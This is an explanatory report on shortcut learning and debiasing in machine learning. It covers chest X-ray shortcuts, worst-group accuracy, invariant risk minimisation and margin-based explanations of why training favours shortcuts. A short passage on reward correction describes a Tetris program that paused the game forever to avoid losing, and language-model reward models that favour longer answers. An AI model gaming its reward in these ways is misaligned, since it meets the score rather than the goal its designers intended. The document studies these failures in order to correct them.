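# Why models learn shortcuts, and why removing one often exposes another

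## What shortcuts are and how debiasing tries to remove them

In machine learning, a shortcut is a property of the input that predicts the right answer in the data a model learns from, but not reliably where people later use the model. In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, several research groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind and concluded that most of their performance came from something other than signs of disease.

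X-rays of infected patients were scarce, so the research groups took positive images from one source and negative images from another. In the rebuilt version, 408 positive X-rays came from an online collection of figures cropped from scientific papers and websites, while 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Any consistent difference between the two sources separated positive from negative images perfectly. One such difference was the style of the laterality marker, a small letter or token at the image's edge that shows which side is the patient's left or right.

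The models did very well on new X-rays from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. To test whether the markers mattered, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image and measured the change in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model assigns to COVID-19. The swap raised the log-odds of the negative image by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and lowered those of the positive image by 5.63. Swapping random patches of the same size had far less effect. Maps of the influential pixels sometimes highlighted the lungs too, so the models made some use of them. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of such models was probably rare or nonexistent.

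Zech, Badgeley and colleagues had already run a cleaner experiment on a related problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). In their data, 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers then built training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899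 on new patients from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 on patients from Indiana. Indiana supplied only 39 positive cases, so its numbers are rough, but the results show fairly clearly that the model relied more on the hospital when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia.

### Features, labels and distributions

A *feature* is any property of the input that a model's output can depend on, and the *label* is the answer the model learns to predict. The *core feature* is the one the designers want the model to use, because it predicts the label wherever the model is deployed. For the X-ray models, the core feature is the disease's visible effect on the lungs, and the laterality marker is a shortcut. Many papers use "spurious feature" or "bias feature" to mean nearly the same thing as "shortcut". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, reserves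 "shortcut" for cases where a model uses the misleading correlation. For simplicity, this report calls the property itself a shortcut and the model's use of it *reliance*.

Evidence that a model detects a cue is not enough to show that it relies on that cue. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, found a component of an image model that concentrated on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. Yet when they disabled it and two similar components in a diagnostic classifier, the predictions changed on 9.8% of the affected images and 11.7% of the others. They infer that other components carry the same information, but another possible explanation is that the classifier made little use of the text. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) similarly warns that hospital or scanner identity may be recoverable from a model's internal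 representation without driving its answers. The marker swap is better evidence because it changes the cue and measures the effect on the prediction.

Some shortcuts, like the markers, are accidents of data collection, but others reflect real regularities. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so drains and collapsed lungs appear together in hospital X-rays everywhere, but a model that detects drains will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without. In their own tests of MedCLIP, a model pre-trained on medical images and reports, the AUCs were closer, at 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, though some of the drain labels were wrong. Whether a feature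 counts as core also depends on the task. Water behind a bird is a shortcut for identifying the bird but a core feature for classifying its habitat.

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training examples come. Ordinary training, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

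θ̂ = argmin_θ (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; (xᵢ, yᵢ))

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The average estimates the expected loss under the training distribution. The *Bayes-optimal predictor* for a distribution is the predictor with the lowest possible expected loss under that distribution.

Calling the use of a shortcut "rational" means only that it minimises expected loss under the training distribution. It does not imply deliberation, since the optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. The loss does not distinguish legitimate cues from illegitimate ones such as hospital tags. As Muhumuza and Kalenzi note, a shortcut that stays predictive throughout training never incurs a penalty. This definition does not settle whether real training finds the optimum or relies on shortcuts even more than the optimum would.

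An *in-distribution* test uses data from the training distribution, and an *out-of-distribution* test uses data from a different one. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why the difference matters with a toy problem, in which a small network learned to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: judge by shape, judge by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller. These rules all give the same answers on in-distribution data, so even a very large in-distribution test can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to new positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned position.

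However, an out-of-distribution test exposes only the shortcuts that stop working on its data. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in the Spanish images as well as in the original ones. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both sets of images, a model can use it and still pass the test.

### Where the idea came from

People observed shortcut learning in animals before machine learning existed. In the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, until investigators noticed that he was responding to his questioners' facial expressions. Geirhos and colleagues recount a laboratory story about rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze but were smelling the paint. Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning.

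In language processing, the problem appeared in datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Dataset builders paid crowd workers to write many of the sentences. A quick way to write a sentence that follows from another is to delete some words from the original, and Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, trace the heavy word overlap in such pairs to this practice. To write a contradiction, workers often used a negation. In 2018 Gururangan and colleagues reported that words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" were associated with the contradiction label, so a model can score well on data like this by spotting single words. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*,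 turned this finding into a test of robustness.

Researchers had described such failures as dataset bias, covariate shift, annotation artefacts or the Clever Hans effect. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues grouped them as *shortcut learning* and argued that they were symptoms of one problem. The older terms are still in use, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that communities that use different terms still mostly cite their own work.

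### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy can hide reliance on a shortcut, so researchers divide the data into *groups*, one for each combination of label and shortcut value. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. With the counts that *ExMap* (2024) lists, the training set looks like this:

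| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

Consider a rule that uses only the background. It is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95%, and wrong on every image in the two small cells. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min_g (accuracy on group g)

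The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. The 56 waterbirds on land make up little more than 1% of the training images, so getting all of them wrong barely lowers average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, which leaves enough images in the rare groups to measure accuracy on them. When they report average accuracy, they weight the groups by their training proportions, so the background rule would still score about 95%.

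The same construction works for other datasets. In natural language inference data, combining three labels with the presence or absence of a negation word gives six groups. The smallest group, sentences that contain a negation word but follow from the sentence they are paired with, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. In every case, someone has to identify the shortcut before defining the groups.

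### The families of debiasing

*Debiasing* is any change to the data, the training or the model that aims to reduce reliance on a shortcut.

Reweighting and resampling make the rare groups count for more. An engineer can repeat the waterbirds on land, discard landbirds on land until the cells match, or change the objective. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

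min_θ max_g E_g[ℓ(θ; (x, y))]

where E_g is the average over group g.

In a second approach, engineers first build a deliberately biased model, weak or restricted, that captures the shortcut. They then train the main model with extra emphasis on the examples the biased model gets wrong. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) describes variants that train the two models side by side. *Just Train Twice* (2021) combines elements of both approaches. It treats the examples an initial model gets wrong as a stand-in for the rare groups and gives them extra weight in another round of training, so the training images need no group labels.

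Editing inputs means changing the examples themselves, such as by masking the hospital marker, pasting the bird onto a different background, or writing a counterfactual version of a sentence so that the suspicious word no longer appears with its usual label.

Filtering data means deleting examples that let a model use the shortcut. In adversarial filtering, as Du and colleagues describe it, a committee of strong baseline models helps detect the artefacts that make the shortcut possible, and the dataset's builders remove the examples that contain them.

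Correcting the reward is a way to debias systems that learn from scores instead of labels. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was meant to learn Tetris but instead learned to pause the game forever so that it never lost. A similar problem arises with language models, whose developers often train a *reward model* on people's judgements of which response is better, then use its scores to train the language model. If people tend to prefer the longer responses, length can become a shortcut to a high score. Developers can correct this by changing the preference data or adjusting the score so that a response no longer scores higher just for being longer.

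Reweighting needs examples in every cell. In the COVID-19 data the two rare cells were empty, because no positive image came from the hospital that supplied the negatives, and no weight can make up for missing examples. Debiasing is also limited by its *coverage*, the set of shortcuts it addresses. Du and colleagues point out that refining a dataset removes only a limited number of recognised biases and may leave others that people find hard to spot.

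Suppose the waterbird photographs also carried a photographer's signature and the landbird photographs mostly did not. Two labels, two backgrounds and the presence or absence of a signature make eight cells. A designer who knows only about the backgrounds can balance them perfectly and still leave the signature as predictive as before. To detect this, a tester needs a *flip group*, a set of test examples on which some chosen shortcuts point to the wrong label while the others point to the right one. In this example, the group is unsigned waterbirds on water and signed landbirds on land. If errors on that group rise after the designer balances the backgrounds, *shortcut substitution* has occurred, meaning that the model depends more on one shortcut, or makes more errors because of it, after another is removed. Vision researchers call this the Whac-A-Mole effect, after the arcade game in which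 another mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

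## Why the best predictor for the training data uses the shortcut

A toy problem with a core cue and a single shortcut is enough to show why a predictor would use a shortcut at all.

### Weighing two cues

Suppose the label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A core cue C, also +1 or −1, matches the label with probability p, and a shortcut S matches it with probability r. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so that for a fixed label, whether one cue is right has no bearing on whether the other is. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the label is +1:

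P(Y = +1 | C, S) / P(Y = −1 | C, S) = [P(C | Y = +1) / P(C | Y = −1)] × [P(S | Y = +1) / P(S | Y = −1)]

When C is +1, the first factor is p/(1 − p), and when C is −1, it is the inverse. The second factor works the same way with r. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log-odds of Y = +1: C · ln(p/(1 − p)) + S · ln(r/(1 − r))

Each cue therefore counts for or against the label with a weight equal to its own log-odds. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) proves a more general version, in which the cues can take any values and the two labels need not be equally common. The best predictor then adds the log-odds from each cue and subtracts the log-odds of the label's base rate, which the sum would otherwise count twice.

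Now let the core cue be right 90% of the time and the shortcut 95%. Their weights are ln 9 ≈ 2.20 and ln 19 ≈ 2.94. When the cues agree, the total is 5.14, which corresponds to a probability of 99.4%. When they disagree, the shortcut wins by 0.75, and the optimum assigns its answer a probability of 68%. In 1,000 typical training examples, the cues do as follows:

| | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong |
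|---|---|---|
| **Core cue right** | 855 | 45 |
| **Core cue wrong** | 95 | 5 |

The cues disagree on 140 examples, and the shortcut is right on 95 of them. A predictor that sided with the core cue on those examples would gain 45 correct answers and lose 95. The Bayes-optimal predictor therefore follows the shortcut whenever the two disagree, and its accuracy depends entirely on how the shortcut behaves later:

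| How often the shortcut is right | Optimum for the training data | Core cue alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 95% | 90% |
| 50%, uninformative | 50% | 90% |
| 5%, reversed | 5% | 90% |

The best predictor for the training data uses the core cue only to set its confidence. Its average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer) is 0.119 in training, compared with 0.199 for the best predictor that uses only the shortcut and 0.325 for the best one that uses only the core cue. If the shortcut reverses, the first predictor's loss rises to 1.46, about twice the 0.69 that a predictor would get by always answering "50%".

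The same thing happens with continuous quantities. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one variable causes the target and another is an effect of it. Suppose the cause predicts the target with a noise variance of 10, while the effect is a copy of the target with a noise variance of 1. The best linear predictor then puts a weight of 1/11 on the cause and 10/11 on the effect, because the effect is a more precise measurement of the target. Interfering with the effect later can make this predictor's error arbitrarily large.

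### When the shortcut adds information

The best predictor uses the shortcut S only if S carries information about the label Y that the core feature C lacks. Suppose S is a noisy copy of C that matches it 95% of the time, whatever the label. S is then right on 86% of examples, but it adds no information about the label once C is known, so the best predictor doesn't need it. The conditional mutual information I(Y; S | C) measures how much information S adds, and it equals the reduction in average log loss from using S as well as C. In the worked example, it is 0.325 − 0.119 = 0.206.

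*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a feature as spurious if it adds information about the target beyond the core feature during training but adds none in deployment.

A predictor can also use a shortcut without letting it overrule the core cue. If the shortcut were right only 80% of the time, its weight would be 1.39, less than the core cue's 2.20. The best predictor would then always give the core cue's answer, but with 97% confidence when the shortcut agreed and 69% when it did not. Its accuracy would stay at 90% even if the shortcut reversed, so a test that measured only accuracy would not detect that it used the shortcut. With equally common labels, the shortcut overrules the core cue only when r is greater than p.

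At the other extreme, if the core cue is always right, a shortcut adds no information, and the best predictor does not need it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, point out that several standard benchmarks are like this. In Waterbirds, for example, the bird's body determines the label. Ordinary training still produces models that rely on the background, so that reliance needs a different explanation, which the next section discusses.

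The argument that the best predictor uses the shortcut is strongest when the core feature predicts the label imperfectly. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that this depends partly on where the labels come from. If people label images by looking at them, the image nearly determines the label. But if the label for an X-ray comes from a biopsy, the visible signs may leave doubt about the label, and a hospital tag or scanner type can then add information, as the hospital did in the pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues.

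### The price of ignoring the shortcut

An *invariant* predictor uses only features whose relationship with the label stays the same across conditions. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, stress that even the best invariant predictor differs from the Bayes-optimal one, because it ignores informative features that are unstable. In the worked example, ignoring the shortcut lowers in-distribution accuracy by five points, and no improvement in training can recover them without using the shortcut again.

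Arjovsky and colleagues used Colored MNIST, a dataset based on a standard collection of handwritten digits, to show how relying on a shortcut can lower test accuracy. The task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped the label on a quarter of the images, so a model that recognises every digit still matches the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green so that the colour matched the label on 80% of images in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. A network trained with ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. One trained on greyscale versions of the images did much worse in training, at 73.5%, but scored 73.0% in the test.

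Tanaka and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a practical task, predicting which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they encounter, so stretching the scale of those values doesn't affect their performance. A model with all the usual features explained 85% of the variance on the original test problems but only 23% after the researchers stretched the scales. A model restricted to features that stretching doesn't affect explained 45% both times. However, when the researchers recomputed the full set of features from ranks instead of values, the model explained 66% both times. This suggests that the restricted model did worse on the original problems partly because its features were poor, and not only because they were invariant.

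### Why more of the same data does not help

More data from the same distribution makes the estimate of each cue's reliability more precise. This brings the trained model closer to the optimum for that distribution, which uses the shortcut. With 100 training examples, the two cues in the worked example disagree about 14 times, and the core cue could be right more often by luck. With a million examples, they disagree about 140,000 times, and the shortcut is right in about 95,000 of those cases. Lopez-Paz (2026) also warns in *Against All Likelihood* that more data from the same distribution may only reinforce a bias.

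The common practice of shuffling data can make this problem worse. The handwriting data behind MNIST came from different writers under different conditions. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the people who prepared MNIST shuffled the data so that the training and test sets contained similar mixes of writers. This removed the evidence of which patterns hold from one writer to the next. Splitting the shuffled data again at random does not restore that evidence, since each part follows the same distribution as the whole.

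Could a cleverer algorithm recover the stable cue from the pooled data? Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that in general it cannot. Their example has two binary cues with the following joint distribution:

| | Second cue right | Second cue wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First cue right** | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| **First cue wrong** | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Overall, the first cue is right 75% of the time and the second 85%. If the data came equally from two sources, the first cue may have been right 75% of the time in both, while the second was right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The first cue would then be the stable one. Alternatively, the second cue may have been right 85% of the time in both sources, while the first was right 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, which would make the second cue the stable one. Both possibilities produce the same table, so an algorithm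 that sees only inputs and labels must return the same predictor for both, even though the right answer is different. The theorem extends this to a broad class of causal models. For any distribution generated by such a model, another model generates the same data but has different stable features.

Lin and colleagues tested this on images. Colored MNIST fits the first history, since the digit's shape is the stable cue. For the second, they built a companion dataset in which colour is the stable cue and shape is the shortcut. A method that infers the hidden sources from an initial model's errors reached 67.2% on the Colored MNIST test but 17.8% on the companion. ERM reached 14.5% on Colored MNIST and 80.1% on the companion. It did well on the companion because the stable cue there was also the stronger one.

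Methods that need no information about groups or sources therefore depend on an assumption about what shortcuts look like. Just Train Twice, for example, assumes that the first model's errors mark the rare groups. That may often be true, but the training data can't confirm it.

### What several environments add

We can tell the two histories apart if we know which source each example came from, such as a hospital, country or year. Researchers call these sources *environments*. In the first history, the first cue has a log-odds weight of 1.10 in both environments, but the second cue's weight is 1.39 in one and 2.20 in the other, so no single weight on the second cue is right for both.

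*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced with Colored MNIST, turns this observation into a training objective. It splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns those features into an answer. It then minimises the total loss over the training environments, subject to a constraint:

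min over Φ, w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), where w must minimise Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every environment e

Here Rᵉ is the expected loss in environment e. If Φ passes on the colour, the best classifier differs between environments and the constraint fails. If Φ passes on only the shape, one classifier is best everywhere. Because this problem is hard to solve directly, the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

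min over Φ of Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w · Φ) at w = 1)²]

The penalty is zero when scaling the predictor's output slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment. λ sets the weight of invariance relative to fit. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 70.8% accuracy in training and 66.9% in the test, where ERM reached 17.1%. When Lin and colleagues gave IRM the true environments, it worked on both of their datasets, with test accuracies of 66.4% and 84.7%.

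Lin and colleagues also developed a method for data without environment labels. It learns how to divide the data into environments using side information, such as the time or place of collection, and looks for the division that maximizes the penalty on unstable features. This works only if the side information tracks changes in the shortcut.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) showed that some of IRM's known weaknesses appear even with two binary cues and unlimited data. In its example, the core cue is right 90% of the time, and the shortcut is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When the shortcut is right only 10% of the time, the squared-error loss is 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the solution that IRMv1, the practical version of IRM, approaches as λ grows.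 That solution relies on the shortcut more than ERM does. This is possible because the penalty tests only whether rescaling the output would reduce the loss, and some mixtures of the two cues pass that test. Adding more training environments does not help if the shortcut is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

Sampling noise is another problem for IRM. Kamath and colleagues changed the cues' error rates in three environments by half a percentage point or less, as a finite sample might. When the penalty was strictly enforced, the only remaining solution was a predictor that always outputs zero. A smaller λ can avoid this, but there is no principled way to choose λ. Kamath and colleagues also note that IRM's settings in the original Colored MNIST experiment were chosen partly by their performance on the test environment, which gave IRM an advantage over ERM.

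Rosenfeld and colleagues showed that when the features combine linearly, IRM needs more environments than there are dimensions in which the unstable features vary. Otherwise, some predictor that uses unstable features satisfies the constraint and has a lower loss than the best invariant one. In the non-linear case, they constructed a predictor that nearly satisfies the constraint and matches the invariant one on almost all the training data, but behaves like ERM on test data far from the training environments. Even when the environments contain enough information, finding the invariant features may take too much computation. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this for some problems, assuming that a related search problem is hard. It also finds that the data needed can grow with the inverse square of the difference between environments,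 so that halving the difference would quadruple the data.

The most recent tests are more encouraging. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) added three types of shortcut to three text-classification datasets. In one version, they inserted a word that matched the label 70% of the time in one environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. Across all nine combinations, IRM's accuracy was 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM's in distribution, but 6.9 to 58.1 points higher when the shortcut reversed.

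These conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model and built the environments so that the shortcut's strength would vary. In their review of earlier work on text, IRM helped little when the environments were naturally occurring genres, and helped more when researchers designed the environments around a known bias. IRM does not need anyone to label the shortcut in each example, but it seems to work best when someone already suspects what the shortcut is.

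### Is it rational to use the shortcut?

If "rational" means only minimising expected loss under the training distribution, the model in the worked example was rational to use the shortcut, because the shortcut was the better cue in training. Arjovsky and colleagues agree to this extent, writing that machines "justifiably inherit" the biases in their data.

The opposing view is that the designer never wanted the lowest loss on the training distribution. What the designer wanted was a predictor that works across a family of distributions, most of which nobody has sampled. Arjovsky and colleagues write this target as the worst loss over all the environments in the family:

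R_OOD(f) = max over e of Rᵉ(f)

Suppose the family in the worked example includes every level of reliability for the shortcut from 5% to 95%, while the core cue stays at 90%. When the shortcut is right exactly half the time, it carries no information, so no predictor can beat 90%. The core cue alone achieves 90% at every level, so it has the best possible worst-case accuracy. The best predictor for the training data is only 5% accurate in its worst case, so using the shortcut is a mistake if the goal is worst-case accuracy.

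Some designers want the highest average accuracy rather than the best worst case. Suppose the shortcut will reverse with probability q and otherwise keep working as in training. The predictor that follows it then has an expected accuracy of (95 − 90q)%, which is above 90% as long as q is below 1 in 18, or about 5.6%. Such a designer would be right to keep the shortcut if they thought reversal was less likely than that, even though nearly every answer would be wrong in a reversal. Whether the shortcut is a mistake therefore depends on which conditions the designer expects and how much they care about accuracy in the worst ones.

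Lopez-Paz, one of IRM's inventors, goes further and argues that likelihood is the wrong standard. In his view, a true pattern is one that holds when circumstances change, and a model of the true process may have a higher training error than one that exploits spurious correlations. His example is a network that adds three-digit binary numbers perfectly but may fail on four-digit ones, because nothing in its training distinguished the general rule from a table of memorised sums.

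This is a good argument against treating low training loss as evidence that a model has learned the right rule. But invariance is always relative to some set of changes. The data do not determine that set, so someone has to choose it, and Lopez-Paz's standard therefore also depends on what the designer wants.

It seems that the predictor is optimal for the problem it was trained on, but the designer posed the wrong problem. When the shortcut adds information, correcting the model's reliance on it requires different data, a different objective or knowledge about deployment that the training set lacks. A better optimiser or a larger sample would be enough if the reliance came only from poor optimisation.

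### Checking a shortcut before using it

Eastwood and colleagues propose deciding separately in each new setting whether to use the shortcut, rather than using or discarding it everywhere, as in both views so far. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, first learns a predictor from stable features. In a new setting, it uses that predictor's predictions as provisional labels to learn how the unstable features relate to the label there. It needs examples from the new setting, but they can be unlabeled.

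The worked example shows how this is possible. In training, the core cue and the shortcut agree on 86% of examples. If the shortcut reverses, they agree on only 14%, and anyone can measure that without knowing a single label. Given an agreement rate a and a core cue that is right with probability p, the shortcut's current reliability is:

r = (a − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

With a = 0.14 and p = 0.90, this gives r = 0.05. The shortcut's weight then changes from +2.94 to −2.94, and the combined predictor is again right 95% of the time, because a cue that is nearly always wrong is as informative as one that is nearly always right.

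Eastwood and colleagues tested Stable Feature Boosting on synthetic data in which the stable feature was right 75% of the time and the unstable one was right 10% of the time on the test data. ERM scored 9.9%, IRM 74.9% and Stable Feature Boosting 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. The gains on real images were smaller. On a benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, accuracy on sketches rose from 65.4% with ERM to 71.8% with Stable Feature Boosting. On a medical imaging dataset, all the methods performed about equally well once properly tuned.

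The method must start with a stable predictor that has accurate confidence levels, and the impossibility result shows that the pooled training data may not be enough to find one. It also assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. If both cues tend to fail on the same blurred images, for instance, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain, and the formula will overstate the shortcut's reliability. The method still reached 88.6% on a synthetic dataset that broke this assumption, but the researchers suspect the violation was weak in the test data.

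## Why training favours the shortcut even when the intended feature is enough

Ordinary training can produce a model that relies on a shortcut even when the core feature alone determines the label. Puli and colleagues showed this with a linear model and artificial inputs of 300 numbers each. One number was the label itself, +1 or −1, which made it a perfect core feature. Another was a shortcut of magnitude 10 whose sign matched the label in 90% of the training examples. The other 298 were random noise. They trained the model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut's sign matched the label only 10% of the time.

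The model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about one billionth, but its test accuracy was below 40%. Even after 50,000 passes through the data, test accuracy was still no better than chance. A model that used only the core feature would have scored 100% in both training and test. Because the training loss was so low, training can't have failed by getting stuck before it fit the data. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent (the usual training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss) found one that does poorly on the test data.

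### The pull towards large features

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The sign of the score is the model's answer. An example's *margin* m is its score multiplied by its correct label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the answer is right. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is ln(1 + e^(−m)), which falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once the model classifies every training example correctly, gradient descent can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, although the weights never stop growing, their direction approaches that of the *maximum-margin* solution, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

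A preference for small weights is a preference for large features. Suppose the core feature is +1 or −1 and the shortcut is +3 or −3, and that both always match the label in training. Three ways to give every example a margin of 1 are:

| | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Core only** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Shortcut only** | 0 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| **Maximum margin** | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

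The maximum-margin weights are in the ratio 1 to 3, the same as the features' magnitudes. Gradient descent starting from zero follows this direction from the first step, because every example pushes the weights along (1, 3). If the shortcut is flipped in a positive example, the score is proportional to 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8, so the model misclassifies the example even though the core feature is right. For a shortcut of magnitude B, the score is proportional to 1 − B², because B appears in both the input and the weight. The model therefore misclassifies flipped examples whenever the shortcut is larger than the core feature.

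The same arithmetic shows how removing one shortcut can expose another. With a second shortcut of magnitude 2, the weights are proportional to (1, 3, 2). If only the second shortcut flips, the score is 1 + 9 − 4 = 6. The answer is still right because the first shortcut outweighs the second, and this hides the model's reliance on the second. If a designer then balances the data so that the first shortcut no longer predicts the label, the weights become proportional to (1, 0, 2), and the same example scores 1 − 4 = −3, which is wrong.

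### Why a few counterexamples may not help

In the example with one shortcut, a single counterexample would stop the model from using the shortcut. If the shortcut is flipped in one training example, the weights must satisfy both w_core + 3·w_shortcut ≥ 1 and w_core − 3·w_shortcut ≥ 1. The smallest weights that do so are w_core = 1 and w_shortcut = 0.

A large model can also memorise the counterexample. Suppose every training example has a quirk that no other example shares, and that the model can read it as a private feature of magnitude 10. This is a simplified version of the noise in the experiment by Puli and colleagues, where each example's 298 noise values form a vector of length about 17, roughly perpendicular to every other example's. If examples with the shortcut intact are very numerous, the maximum-margin solution is as follows:

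| Counterexamples in training | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Score of a new positive example with the shortcut flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.80 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.29 | −0.74 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.22 | −0.32 |
| 23 | 0.51 | 0.16 | +0.02 |

With one counterexample, the model hardly changes its use of the shortcut. It reaches perfect training accuracy by putting a weight of 0.17 on that example's quirk, which raises the example's margin from −0.74 to 1. The model still misclassifies a new example with a flipped shortcut, because it hasn't memorised that example's quirk. The core feature outweighs the shortcut only once there are 23 counterexamples, or 89 if the quirks had a magnitude of 20.

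Each example a model memorises requires larger weights, so memorising a few exceptions takes much less weight than memorising the whole dataset. The solution with the smallest weights can therefore be to use the shortcut for the majority and memorise the rest. Nagarajan and colleagues analysed this in 2021 and called the imbalance that causes it *geometric skew*.

They also describe a *statistical skew*, which can keep a model dependent on the shortcut even when it can't memorise. In the version without quirks, if the shortcut is right on a fraction p of the training examples, the maximum-margin solution is still (1, 0), but gradient descent approaches it slowly. Examples where the shortcut is right push its weight up, and examples where it is wrong push it down. The two effects cancel when the shortcut contributes ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) to the score, which is 1.47 for p = 95% and 3.45 for p = 99.9%.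 The core feature's contribution keeps growing, but only logarithmically with training time. The shortcut's share of the score therefore shrinks very slowly, and a model trained for a normal length of time still uses it.

Giving the shortcut some weight does not always cause errors. Puli and colleagues raise this objection to the geometric account, citing an example in which the shortcut has a positive weight but test accuracy is 100%. They therefore proved the stronger claim that the shortcut contributes more to the score than the core feature does when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, the noise has enough dimensions for the model to memorise those exceptions, and the shortcut is large enough. The model then does no better than chance on new exceptions. In the proof, memorising an exception's noise raises its margin in proportion to the number of noise dimensions, while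 the disturbance to other examples grows only with the square root of that number. In their experiment, accuracy was about 90% on test examples where the shortcut was right and 30% where it was wrong.

That model had fewer weights than training examples. Earlier work had often blamed shortcut learning on having more, but this result shows that models can learn shortcuts without that excess capacity.

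### Making the margins equal

When a model leans on a shortcut, the examples where the shortcut is right get larger margins than the exceptions. Puli and colleagues therefore propose *margin control*, a family of losses that stop rewarding margins beyond a certain size. One version, which Pezeshki and colleagues had introduced earlier for a different reason, adds a penalty on the squared score f(x):

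ln(1 + e^(−m)) + λ·f(x)²

Making an answer very confident now increases the loss overall, so training pushes all the margins towards the same value. Puli and colleagues proved that in their linear problem, with fewer dimensions than examples, only weights that use the core feature alone give every training example the same margin.

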